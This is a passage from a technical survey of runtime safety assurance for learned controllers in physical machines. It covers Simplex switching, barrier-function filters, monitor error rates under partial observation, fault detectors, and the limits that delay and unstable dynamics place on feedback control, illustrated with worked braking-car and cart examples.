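The computation has to finish before the next check, and the switch has to work. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) shows how a proof can cover a software crash. Both controllers and the monitor run on one computer. If the software does not confirm in every control cycle that the monitor and the fallback ran on time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer from read-only storage. During the restart, the motors hold the last command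 they received.

This changes the definition of R. From every state in R, the fallback must have a single command that keeps the machine safe and returns it to R, whether the motors apply that command for one control cycle or hold it through a restart. A slower restart makes R smaller, and for some machines R is empty. An alternative design, System-Level Simplex, avoids this problem by adding a dedicated computer.

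Jagtap and colleagues still assume that the hardware is reliable and that the fallback runs at least once after each restart. They also assume that software faults can stop the fallback and the monitor from producing output but cannot change that output. Their proof therefore covers a fallback that produces no output, but not one that produces wrong output.

### Returning control and retraining

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in charge permanently once it takes over. That is safe, but a single bad command then ends the mission. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex can return control to the learned controller, but only from states where the forward test would not immediately trigger another switch. One version of this rule simulates the learned controller for a set number of steps and returns control if no switch would occur in that time. A simpler version waits until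 the state is far enough from the switching boundary.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) return control once the Lyapunov function V has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value at the edge of a certified ellipsoid. With a fraction of one half, the trolley would switch to its fallback at a radius of 1.41 and back at a radius of 1.

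A poor return rule does not make the machine unsafe, because the forward test resumes as soon as the learned controller regains control. For the same reason, engineers can change the learned controller without redoing the proof. Neural Simplex does this by retraining the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, which the machine does not carry out, and a simulation works out where each one would have led. Any action that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty.

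An alternative to penalties is to train the network on the fallback's safe actions, but Phan and colleagues argue that this could reduce performance because the network would learn to behave like the fallback. They also compared penalties with a reinforcement-learning method that replaces each unsafe action with the fallback's action and trains on the replacement. On a simulated pendulum, networks trained on replacements proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties proposed none. A likely reason is that the networks trained on replacements never received a bad score for their own unsafe actions.

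### Checking a plan instead of proving a fallback

Engineers have no direct method for building a provably safe fallback and monitor for nonlinear machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement for a verified fallback. The fallback can be a neural network, and can even be wrong, because the monitor checks its plans while the machine runs.

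At each step, the learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with it. The monitor simulates the sequence or, if the model includes disturbances, computes every state the sequence could lead to. It accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the machine would stay out of forbidden states while carrying out the sequence and while repeating the last command forever afterwards. An accepted sequence replaces the one in memory; otherwise, the old one stays. The machine then carries out the next command in memory.

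Suppose the car is 40 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and its learned controller keeps commanding 3 m/s² of acceleration. The first plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop, which takes 36.4 metres, so the monitor accepts it. The second plan needs 37.4 metres and the car has 38.0 left, so the monitor accepts that too. The third needs 38.5 metres with only 35.9 left, so the monitor rejects it. The car then carries out the braking part of the second plan and stops 0.6 metres short of the obstacle.

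The proof is another induction. The plan in memory is safe at the start, it remains safe as the machine follows it, and only another safe plan can replace it. If a check takes too long, the machine keeps following the plan it already has. The designer needs one safe plan for the starting state and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe plan, but no longer needs a fallback that works from every state in a region.

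The monitor still relies on an accurate model, and a stored plan, unlike feedback, does not correct errors as they arise. In the scalar machine from the previous section, where the next x is x + u + w, a steady disturbance of 1 would add 1 to the error at every step of a fixed plan. No fixed plan stays safe forever there, however distant the walls, but the feedback u = −0.5x holds the error to 2. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the plan in a region where a simple feedback controller is stable and letting that controller take over. Using the simple controller as the whole fallback would confine the machine to that region, which may be small.

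In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues extend the method to groups of robots by blending the two controllers' commands. Blending two stable controllers can make a machine unstable, as the previous section showed, but here the monitor checks the blended plan before any robot follows it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

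Safety filters, which alter an unsafe command instead of switching controllers, often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's choice that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant chosen by the designer. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer.

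For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance: h = d − v²/(2b). Working out ḣ turns the condition into a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 2 per second, the car at 20 m/s may accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² when it is 45 metres from the obstacle. At 40 metres it has to brake at 2 m/s², and at 33.3 metres at the full 6. The Simplex monitor would leave the car alone at 40 metres and then brake at full force from about 36. The filter is gentler but starts sooner. With α = 1, it would already be braking at 2.5 m/s² at 45 metres. (A filter that updates every 0.1 seconds also needs a margin for the time between updates, like the switch.)

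This filter still contains a fallback, full braking, which satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more and so guarantees that a solution exists. The designer therefore had to know the recoverable region to write down h. Jäger and colleagues note that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators is still an open problem. Constraints can also conflict. If a lorry close behind means the car must not brake harder than 4 m/s², but the obstacle ahead requires 6 m/s², no command satisfies both.

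A predictive safety filter replaces the barrier function with a short plan. At each step, it searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command and brings the machine to a region where a known controller can keep it safe. If the search fails or runs out of time, the machine follows the rest of the previous plan, as in Black-Box Simplex. The end region can be small, because the machine only has to be able to reach it. The drawback is that the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

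### Requirements with deadlines

Some safety requirements concern timing as well as position and speed. For a system of two connected water tanks, Maderbacher and colleagues require the controller to refill the right-hand tank to 0.3 metres within 30 time units whenever its level falls below 0.12 metres. They also require a racing car to leave the kerb within 2 time units of driving onto it.

A low water level is not forbidden by itself, so the method adds a clock to the state and treats a missed deadline as a forbidden state. The induction then works as before. A water level that is recoverable with 25 time units left may be unrecoverable with 5. An advanced controller that never adds water can stay in charge until the last moment when the fallback can still meet the deadline.

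The recovery may also need a deadline. The basic proof shows that the machine stays in R, but not how soon it returns to its target. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course.

### Small regions and needless switching

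Mehmood and colleagues' definition of a correct monitor includes one that rejects everything the learned controller proposes. Such a monitor keeps the machine safe but makes the learned controller useless, so they also prove a second theorem, on transparency. It shows that the learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the fallback and monitor are both optimal. A fallback is optimal if it finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and a monitor is optimal if it accepts every safe plan.

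Real designs fall short of this, and the main objection to Simplex is that the region a designer can certify is often much smaller than the true one. For example, when the trolley is at rest 1.9 metres from its target, it is well outside the certified circle, yet the same fallback would bring it back without touching the wall or reaching the motor's limit. The certificate leaves out this safe state because a circle is the wrong shape for the true region. Designers also lose part of the region by allowing for the worst value of every unknown quantity, and by rounding up the reachable states at each step of a long calculation.

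According to Foo's summary, Sha replies that the simple controller will not restrict the complex one, because the complex one usually has a smaller stability envelope. This is plausible when both controllers hold a machine near the same target and the complex one is tuned for precision. It is less convincing for a learned controller meant to go where a cautious one would not. For example, one of the racing controllers that Maderbacher and colleagues used follows an optimised line close to the edge of the track, and their original certified region often did not extend that far.

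A more general approach is to do part of the proof while the machine runs. For the trolley at 1.9 metres, the monitor could compute the fallback's path from there and confirm that it enters the circle. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines offline analysis with reachability computations during operation. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, this more than doubled the region that could be verified, and the computation ran on small embedded processors.

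Maderbacher and colleagues also store the results, so the region grows with use. In one small example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial certified region runs from −1 to 2. When a command from the advanced controller would move x to 4, the software proves that the fallback can recover from there and extends the region. The proof fails at 6 because the fallback would let x keep rising past 8. The software then finds a repair: two "down" commands that bring x back to 4, which it adds to the fallback. A further repair extends the region to 8.

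For the racing car, a check against the stored region took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof that extended the region took less than a second. Repairs were much slower. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment. Trying to certify a larger area with each proof reduces the number of proofs but makes more of them fail. When they quadrupled the margin around each state, the number of successful extensions fell from 2,945 to 803, and the number of fallback interventions rose from 123 to 268.

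A designer can also provide several fallbacks. At 30 m/s, the car needs 75 metres to stop, but with the same grip it could move 3 metres sideways in 42 metres. If the next lane is free, the learned controller can keep control for longer, since only one of the two manoeuvres has to work. Jäger and colleagues apply this idea to a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They certify a slow and a fast path-following controller in advance, with a separate region for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the regions for the curvatures it expects during a recovery. This gives a larger region than requiring safety on every possible bend, but the proof then depends on the forecast of the path ahead. The lookups took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

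None of this prevents chattering, the rapid switching between controllers that can wear out actuators and make motion jerky. When an advanced controller tried to keep the water tanks as full as possible, Maderbacher and colleagues' software extended the region a few times, and then the two controllers alternated rapidly with the tanks nearly full. Enlarging the region only moves the boundary where the switching occurs. The return rules of Phan and colleagues and of Jäger and colleagues address chattering directly by making the learned controller wait until the machine is well inside the region. Filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations in the state near the edge of the safe region can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly.

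A larger region also removes safety margin that may have been compensating for errors in the model. If switching at 36.4 metres would be enough, a car that switches at 40 can tolerate a slightly damp road. Jäger and colleagues found that predicting one control cycle ahead was enough in a simulation that matched their model. On the physical robot, they had to predict at least ten cycles ahead, which made it switch earlier.

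## What the monitor must know

In a Simplex design, engineers can change the learned controller without redoing the safety proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this property separation. The safety argument depends on the monitor, so a bad learned component reduces performance but not safety. Separation is valuable because developers update learned components far more often than they could recertify the whole machine. But the proof assumed that the monitor knows the exact state and makes no mistakes, while many real monitors are themselves statistical tests or neural networks working from noisy measurements. Wan and colleagues set out conditions under which separation still holds.

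### Repeated tries at an imperfect test

Say a monitor tests each proposed action and wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones. With one proposal per decision, the risk is at most 5%. Many learned planners, however, respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If every available action is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the monitor rejects ten proposals in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The planner therefore gets an unsafe action through with probability 0.40. After 50 tries, the probability is 0.92. For an error rate of α and n tries, it is

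1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

Repeated tries can raise the risk even if the planner is not malicious. How fast it grows depends on how the errors are related. Tests that all use the same noisy measurement may err together, in which case the risk stays at the single-test rate of 5%. If no two errors ever coincide, the risks add up, and one of 20 tries is certain to succeed.

An update that let a planner make 50 tries instead of one could thus raise the risk from 5% to 92% with no change to the monitor, so safety would depend on the planner rather than being separate from it.

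### Certifying a set of actions

The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Each decision then has three steps:

1. From the measurements, the monitor computes a set of states, C, that very probably contains the machine's true state.
2. It keeps only the actions that are safe in every state in C, meaning that the fallback could still rescue the machine afterwards.
3. If the learned component's proposal is one of these actions, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

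In the braking car example, the second step makes the monitor switch earlier. At 20 m/s, with exact measurements, it had to switch 36.4 metres from the obstacle. If the speed reading can be off by 1 m/s and the distance reading by 2 metres, it has to switch at a measured 41.9 metres. The extra distance allows for the sensor errors, so worse sensors make the monitor more cautious but not less safe.

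If the calculation in step 2 is correct, an unsafe action can get through only when C misses the true state. That is a single event, however many actions the learned component tries. Wan and colleagues prove that this is the right thing to control. Across all possible learned components, including ones with access to the true state and the sensor noise, the highest probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. (A monitor can still check proposals one at a time if its check is a fixed calculation that meets the same standard. The plan checks of Mehmood and colleagues do, as long as their model is right.)

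Separation also requires that the learned component has no other route to the actuator. A direct connection would break this rule. A shortcut that skips the check when the learned component reports high confidence would also break it, because a faulty component might always report high confidence.

Given these conditions and a fallback certified in advance, the probability that the machine ever violates its safety requirement during a run is at most

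Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that C misses the true state at some point during the run. εₜ is the probability that the monitor's calculation at step t admits an action that is unsafe for some state in C, and Σ sums these probabilities over the run. η is the risk that remains under the advance certificate, for instance from a disturbance too large for the fallback. None of these terms refers to the learned component. When the state is known exactly, there is one proposal per step and the switching rule is fixed, only η remains, as in the classical Simplex guarantee.

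If εₜ is 0.001 at every step, the sum reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and the bound guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation that makes every εₜ zero and leaves the statistical risk in the state estimate. But if engineers put a separate 95% interval around each of 13 state variables with independent errors, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

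Γ must hold for every possible learned component, which is the condition that fits worst with ordinary machine-learning practice. Engineers often calibrate a statistical estimator on data recorded under one controller. A retrained controller may take the machine to different states, where the calibration no longer holds, and they then have to redo part of the safety argument.

### States that look alike

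Certifying a set of actions cannot make up for information that the sensors don't provide. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 52 metres from an obstacle, the learned controller can safely accelerate for another 0.1 seconds on a dry road. On a wet road it can't, because the car would then need 53.5 metres to stop, although braking immediately would still stop it in 50. If the sensors cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones, the monitor must permit the acceleration equally often on both, so limiting it to 1% of wet-road occasions also limits it to 1% of dry-road occasions.

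Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the rate of false admission, the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action when the machine is in the more dangerous state. The refusal rate, β, is the probability that the monitor rejects the action in the state where it is safe, so 1 − β is the monitor's usefulness. δ measures how well the measurements distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The bound follows because the monitor admits the action in the dangerous state with probability at most ᾱ, and moving to the safe state changes the probability of any decision by at most δ. The monitor therefore admits the action in the safe state with probability at most ᾱ + δ.

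With false admission held to 1%, usefulness is at most 1% when δ is 0, 51% when δ is 0.5, and 91% when δ is 0.9. Collecting more data helps only if the sensors respond differently to cases the monitor should admit and cases it should reject. If wet and dry roads look identical in photographs, taking more photographs won't help, but braking briefly might reveal how much grip the road has.

A designer can make the car safe without resolving the ambiguity. One option is to rule out the dangerous state in advance by never driving in the rain. Another is to allow only actions that are safe in both states, which means treating every road as wet. If no such action exists, the fallback must take over, and it too must work in both states.

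*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the problem on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 85% of trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded in all 20 with an infrared camera as well. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for over half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake once.

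An ordinary accuracy test could easily have hidden the wax problem. A simple classifier using the colour images was 87% accurate at judging whether the wax was too hot, but most of the test cases were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, its accuracy was only 63%.

Information can also disappear after the sensors capture it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a network compressing camera images can give a safe and an unsafe state the same internal representation. A filter that uses this representation must then make the same decision for both.

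### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) or for low confidence in the network's output, rather than estimating whether the fallback can still keep the machine safe. The reasoning is that networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they can also succeed on those and fail on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular methods measure the network's uncertainty or the distance between its internal features instead of unfamiliarity, and that bigger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors.

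In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in synthetic images of a landing approach. It made errors on 20.2% of the test images. They combined three monitors: one checked whether the aircraft was within its intended approach path, one checked for unusual image properties such as brightness, and one checked for unusual activity inside the network. Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, only slightly below its error rate without monitors.

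The results also varied with the kind of image damage. Under light random noise, the image-property monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The monitor of the network's internal activity did worst under heavy noise, where it caught about 6% of errors while the network was wrong on 82% of images. These monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones should do better, but a monitor that takes its signal from the network may fail along with it.

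A monitor can also raise its alarm too late. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks, with faults such as noisy sensors and stuck actuators. They set the thresholds so that each detector raised an alarm on about 5% of fault-free steps. At ten checks per second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average. The mean delay before a fault triggered an alarm ranged from 11 to 225 steps. Even the best detector would have to flag 12.8% of fault-free steps to catch 95% of faulty ones.

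For the car, with checks every 0.1 seconds, 11 steps is 1.1 seconds. If a fault makes the learned controller accelerate at 3 m/s² for that long before the fallback brakes, the car needs about 69 metres to stop instead of 36.4. Since 11 steps is an average, some faults will take longer.

Averaging a detector's score over time makes it more accurate but slower. In one comparison by Mittag and colleagues, averaging over 20 steps raised accuracy from 0.929 to 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but lengthened the mean delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Late sensor readings were especially hard to detect, because an old reading looks normal by itself. The detector with the best overall score reached only about 0.68 on them in two of the tasks.

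An alarm must also leave time for a response that works. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms throughout failed attempts at a task and restarted them from each saved point. This showed the last point at which each attempt was recoverable, meaning roughly that a restart had at least an even chance of success. When the robot simply continued after a restart, every monitor's alarms came after that point in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable point. Randomly timed alarms were often late too, because the chance to recover tended to disappear early. A better response can extend that chance. For one robot policy, 14 of 66 failures were recoverable at some point if the robot simply continued, and 34 were recoverable if it could also run a scripted recovery move.

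False alarms wasted a lot of time in these tasks because each one threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. For one monitor, stopping and resetting the robot at every alarm would have saved time only if false alarms interrupted fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts, but they interrupted 7.25%. However, all of the failures were timeouts, and a designer trying to prevent collisions should accept many more false alarms.

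A learned monitor in the same study had a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new tasks was 26.5%. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that a threshold estimated from testing provides evidence but not a formal guarantee. *RESCUE* also found that monitors that ranked failures above successes well could still make outcomes worse. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise calls for tests of false alarms, misses and usable warning time, because ranking scores alone are not enough.

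### Triggers based on physical state

A trigger based on physical state checks whether the fallback can still keep the machine safe, which is the condition required for the switching proof. It works even when the learned controller confidently drives toward a wall in familiar surroundings, and it does not interrupt harmless behavior just because the surroundings are unfamiliar.

Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) tested the other kind of trigger in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*. A simulated drone flew through caves with a fast learned controller and switched to a slower, more careful one when its situation became too unlike the training data. The table gives the success rates over 100 start and goal positions in each cave.

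| Cave | Learned controller alone | Fallback alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (used in training) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Pillars (new) | 71% | 94% | 92% |
| Tunnels (used in training) | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Chamber (new) | 76% | 86% | 84% |

Switching recovered most of the performance the learned controller lost in the new caves, and in the Chamber it cut the average flight time from the fallback's 133 seconds to 51. But it failed slightly more often than the fallback alone in all four caves. A difference of one or two flights in 100 could be chance in any single cave, but the pattern may have arisen because the trigger did not check whether the fallback could still take over. The fallback also failed on up to 14% of flights, so even perfect switching would not have guaranteed safety.

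The two kinds of trigger can work together, with the early warning improving performance and the physical trigger providing the safety argument. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic lights in *RADICS* (2021). The physical trigger switched to fixed timers when the cars' average speed fell below 4 m/s. A second monitor used recent traffic to simulate what would happen next and could switch earlier. When most of the traffic disappeared, which the learned controller had never seen in training, average speed was 3.42 m/s with the learned controller alone, 4.66 with the physical trigger added, 5.06 with both triggers and 5.90 with the timers alone. Wheatman and colleagues warn that a confidence monitor is not enough by itself. Their method also requires that no single decision can cause total failure, which they think probably rules out self-driving cars.

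Physical triggers can also cause needless interventions. In one test in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a robot had to pass a moving obstacle in a narrow hallway, and its fallback was to retreat into a side pocket. Two of the three designs kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal, leaving the main controller in charge on only 55.3% and 28.8% of steps. The third searched for a later time when the retreat would still work, and it reached the goal with the main controller in charge on 87.5% of steps.

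### What a permanent cap avoids

Feedback that is always on can contain a capped learned term even if nobody detects a fault, as the scalar machine showed. This design therefore avoids the dangers of missed detections, late alarms and failed handovers. Repeated tries don't help a bad predictor defeat this protection either, because the cap is a certified set and the proof covers every output within it. The rule against other routes to the actuator still applies, and the wind estimate of Tang and colleagues breaks it by bypassing their limit.

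A designer can still add a detector that sets the learned term to zero when something looks wrong. The detector's mistakes do limited harm, because a false alarm only removes the benefit of prediction and the proof already covers missed faults.

The capped design is not protected against bad measurements, because its feedback needs accurate measurements as much as a monitor does. If the scalar machine's position sensor is off by 1 unit, the worst lasting error rises from 4 to 5. If the sensor freezes at zero, the feedback stops responding and a steady disturbance pushes the machine away without limit, even when the learned term is zero. Vehicles have the same weakness when one perception network supplies both the learned planner and its fallback. Feedback also cannot control something that no sensor measures. A controller with only a colour camera would have trouble keeping the wax below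 72°C, however tightly the designer capped the learned term.

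## Limits on what feedback alone can do

The proofs for capped learned terms assume feedback that keeps the machine stable by itself, and the switching proofs assume a fallback that works throughout some region. Some machines have no such controller, and others have one only at a lower gain than they use while the predictor is working. Short calculations on simple machines show where these limits are.

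### Delay

Take a cart whose speed equals the command u, and let the feedback rule be u = −ky, where y is the distance from the target and k is the gain. If each command takes effect τ seconds after the measurement behind it, the cart moves according to

ẏ(t) = −k y(t − τ)

With a high gain, the cart reaches the target at a speed that suited an earlier, larger error, so it overshoots. At the stability limit it swings forever, with swings that neither grow nor shrink. A swing y = sin ωt satisfies the equation when the delay is a quarter of a cycle (ωτ = π/2) and k = ω. The feedback is therefore stable only if

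kτ < π/2

A delay of 0.2 seconds limits k to 7.85 per second.

### A predictor inside the loop

The Smith predictor, named after the engineer O. J. M. Smith, who described it in the 1950s, permits a higher gain by simulating the plant (the machine under control). The controller runs a model of the plant with the delay and without it, and acts on

y − yₙ + y₀

Here y is the measurement, yₙ is the delayed model's output, and y₀ is the undelayed model's output. For the cart, y₀ − yₙ is the distance that the last 0.2 seconds of commands will add to the measurement.

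Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives what this does to the loop. If the model is exact, a change of target produces the response

KG/(1 + KG) · e^(−sτ)

where K stands for the controller, G for the plant without its delay, and e^(−sτ) for the delay. Stability depends on the denominator, which no longer contains the delay. The cart still responds 0.2 seconds late, but any positive gain is now stable. The table compares four versions of the cart. Its last column gives the error that remains when something pushes the cart steadily at 1 unit per second.

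| Gain and predictor | After a displacement | Lasting error under a steady push |
|---|---|---|
| k = 12, predictor on | Error shrinks at 12 per second | 0.28 |
| k = 12, predictor removed | Swings triple every 0.72 seconds | None; the cart is unstable |
| k = 4, predictor on | Error shrinks at 4 per second | 0.45 |
| k = 4, predictor removed | Swings shrink at 2.4 per second | 0.25 |

Removing the predictor at k = 12 makes the cart unstable. If the gain drops to 4 at the same moment, the cart is stable but recovers at about a fifth of its former rate. An ordinary wind forecast can fall to zero without any such adjustment, because it does not depend on the controller's own commands. The Smith predictor's output does, which puts it inside the feedback loop. (Some researchers explain the tremor that follows cerebellar damage in a similar way.)

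In the last column, plain feedback at k = 4 ends up slightly closer to the target than the Smith predictor at k = 12. This is because the predictor accounts for the effects of commands but not for the push. The controller has to send a constant command to cancel the push, and the predictor counts that command as movement still to come.

If the gain always stays below 7.85, losing the predictor never makes the cart unstable, but control is slower. Otherwise, a monitor has to detect the loss and lower the gain. At ten checks per second, the fastest detector that Mittag and colleagues tested would take 1.1 seconds on average, long enough for the swings at k = 12 to grow more than fivefold.

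A wrong predictor can be safer here than none. At k = 12, with a model that assumes a delay of 0.2 seconds, the cart stays stable for any actual delay up to 0.50 seconds. This tolerance shrinks at higher gains. At k = 50, a delay 0.05 seconds longer than the model assumes makes the cart unstable. Wafi proves a general version for stable plants. If the loop would correct errors at a rate c without the delay, it stays stable as long as the modelled delay is wrong by less than 1/c. *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) gives a worked example of a slow process with a delay of around 90 seconds, in which a Smith predictor with a somewhat wrong model still did better than a conventional controller without a predictor.

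### Instability

The cart stays where it is if nobody commands it. Many machines instead move away from their target, faster the further they have gone. With growth at rate a, the equation becomes

ẏ(t) = a y(t) − k y(t − τ)

The gain has to exceed a to overcome the growth, while the delay limits it from above. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the longest delay that a gain k can tolerate:

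τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

Lowering k toward a raises this limit, but never above 1/a. Delayed proportional feedback can therefore stabilise the machine only if aτ is below 1. For a = 4 per second, the usable gains are:

| Delay | Gains that stabilise the machine |
|---|---|
| None | Any above 4 |
| 0.1 s | 4 to 13.3 |
| 0.2 s | 4 to 5.5 |
| 0.24 s | 4 to 4.25 |
| 0.3 s | None |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an error more than triples before the first correction arrives. Retuning doesn't help, because every gain is either too weak to stop the error from growing or too strong for a delay that long.

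This impossibility applies to controllers that use only the latest measurement, which *Rapid stabilizability of infinite-dimensional control systems with time delays* (2026) calls static feedback. A controller that also remembers its recent commands can calculate where the machine will be when the next command takes effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues do this with a fixed model. For the machine above, the prediction is

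y(t + τ) = e^(aτ) y(t) + the effect of commands already sent

Feedback on this prediction works at any delay if the model and measurements are exact and the actuator is strong enough.

The Smith predictor in its original form cannot stabilise an unstable plant, though it can handle a single integrator such as the cart (*Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, 2022). The predictor's simulation would be as unstable as the plant, so a small mismatch between them would keep growing. Kunisch and Rodrigues avoid this by starting each prediction from the latest estimate of the state, and *Modified Smith predictor for unstable linear systems* (2025) adapts Smith's scheme for the same purpose.

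Prediction also has limits. In the formula above, the factor e^(aτ) multiplies measurement errors as well as the state, and it equals 3.3 when a = 4 and τ = 0.3. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) derives a bound containing the same factor for a person balancing a stick. The bound holds for every controller, so a better predictor cannot remove it. An unforeseen push also acts on the machine for the full delay τ before any response can arrive. A push of strength 1 moves this machine by 0.58 in that time.

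### Limited actuators

Suppose the actuator can supply at most U in either direction. At a distance y from the target, the machine's own dynamics increase the deviation at a rate ay. Once y exceeds U/a, the actuator is too weak to counter this growth, and no controller can bring the machine back. With a = 4 and U = 2, this limit is 0.5 units from the target.

Anything else that uses up actuator capacity lowers this limit. A steady disturbance of 0.5 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.375, and a capped learned term stuck at 0.5 in the same direction lowers it to 0.25. A cap that would be harmless on a stable machine can therefore take away much of an unstable machine's recoverable region. On its own, a delay of 0.3 seconds cuts the limit from 0.5 to 0.15 if no correction is already on its way.

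In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* (published as Stein, 2003), the control engineer Gunter Stein points out that limits on an actuator's speed have a similar effect. A simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, behaved normally after small commands. But once a command was large enough for the control surfaces to reach their maximum speed, a slightly larger one made the aircraft diverge. An unstable aircraft can also need considerable actuator movement. For one model of the X-29, *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking* (2026) calculates that holding a pitch rate of 16 degrees per second takes at least 6 degrees of elevator deflection.

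### When engineers can design estimation and control apart

Many controllers act on an estimate of the state because their sensors are noisy or incomplete. Under the separation principle, engineers can design the estimator and the controller independently if the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed and the cost is quadratic. The best estimator is the same whatever the controller does, and the best controller treats the estimate as if it were the true state. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the result as an estimation policy followed by an actuation policy.

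This differs from the separation that Wan and colleagues define, in which a safety argument still holds when the learned component changes. It lets engineers design the two parts separately, but it doesn't mean that either can work without the other. If the rule is u = −Kx̂ and the estimate x̂ disappears, the controller can't compute u.

The separation principle works because a command moves a linear system by a known amount, which the estimator can subtract. The remaining uncertainty does not depend on the command, so no command is more informative than another. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) shows that the principle extends to some systems with delays. It also criticises an earlier proof for assuming that control does not influence the observations, an assumption that avoids the hard part of the problem.

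The principle fails when actions also gather information. Suppose a machine follows

next x = x + bu

and b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, because someone may have wired the motor backwards. The average value of b is zero. A controller that plans with this average will calculate that no command has any effect, send none, and never find out which way the motor turns. A small test push would settle the matter in one step.

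In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this combination of steering and learning dual control. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) notes that exact solutions are generally out of reach, but *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) solves a case in which the effect of the command is the only unknown part of the machine's response. The best policy adds random test commands while data are scarce. Once there are enough data, it stops testing and treats its estimates as true, much as under the separation principle.

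For such a machine, the predictor and the controller cannot be fully separated. If the learned part fails, the machine also loses the test commands that kept its estimates up to date, such as the brief braking that reveals how much grip a road has. This loss matters most after damage, when the effect of each command may have changed and a fallback may need to learn the new effects. A cap or a monitor can also interfere with test commands, because software that checks only whether the machine is moving toward its target will classify them as errors.

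### Unstable aircraft

The X-29 aircraft is an example of a machine with no safe state nearby. Stein writes that if its controller fails, the pilot must eject or die. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to improve its efficiency, which made it much more unstable at subsonic speeds. In the worst conditions, a pitch error doubled every 0.12 seconds (a growth rate of about 6 per second). Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not keep up for long.

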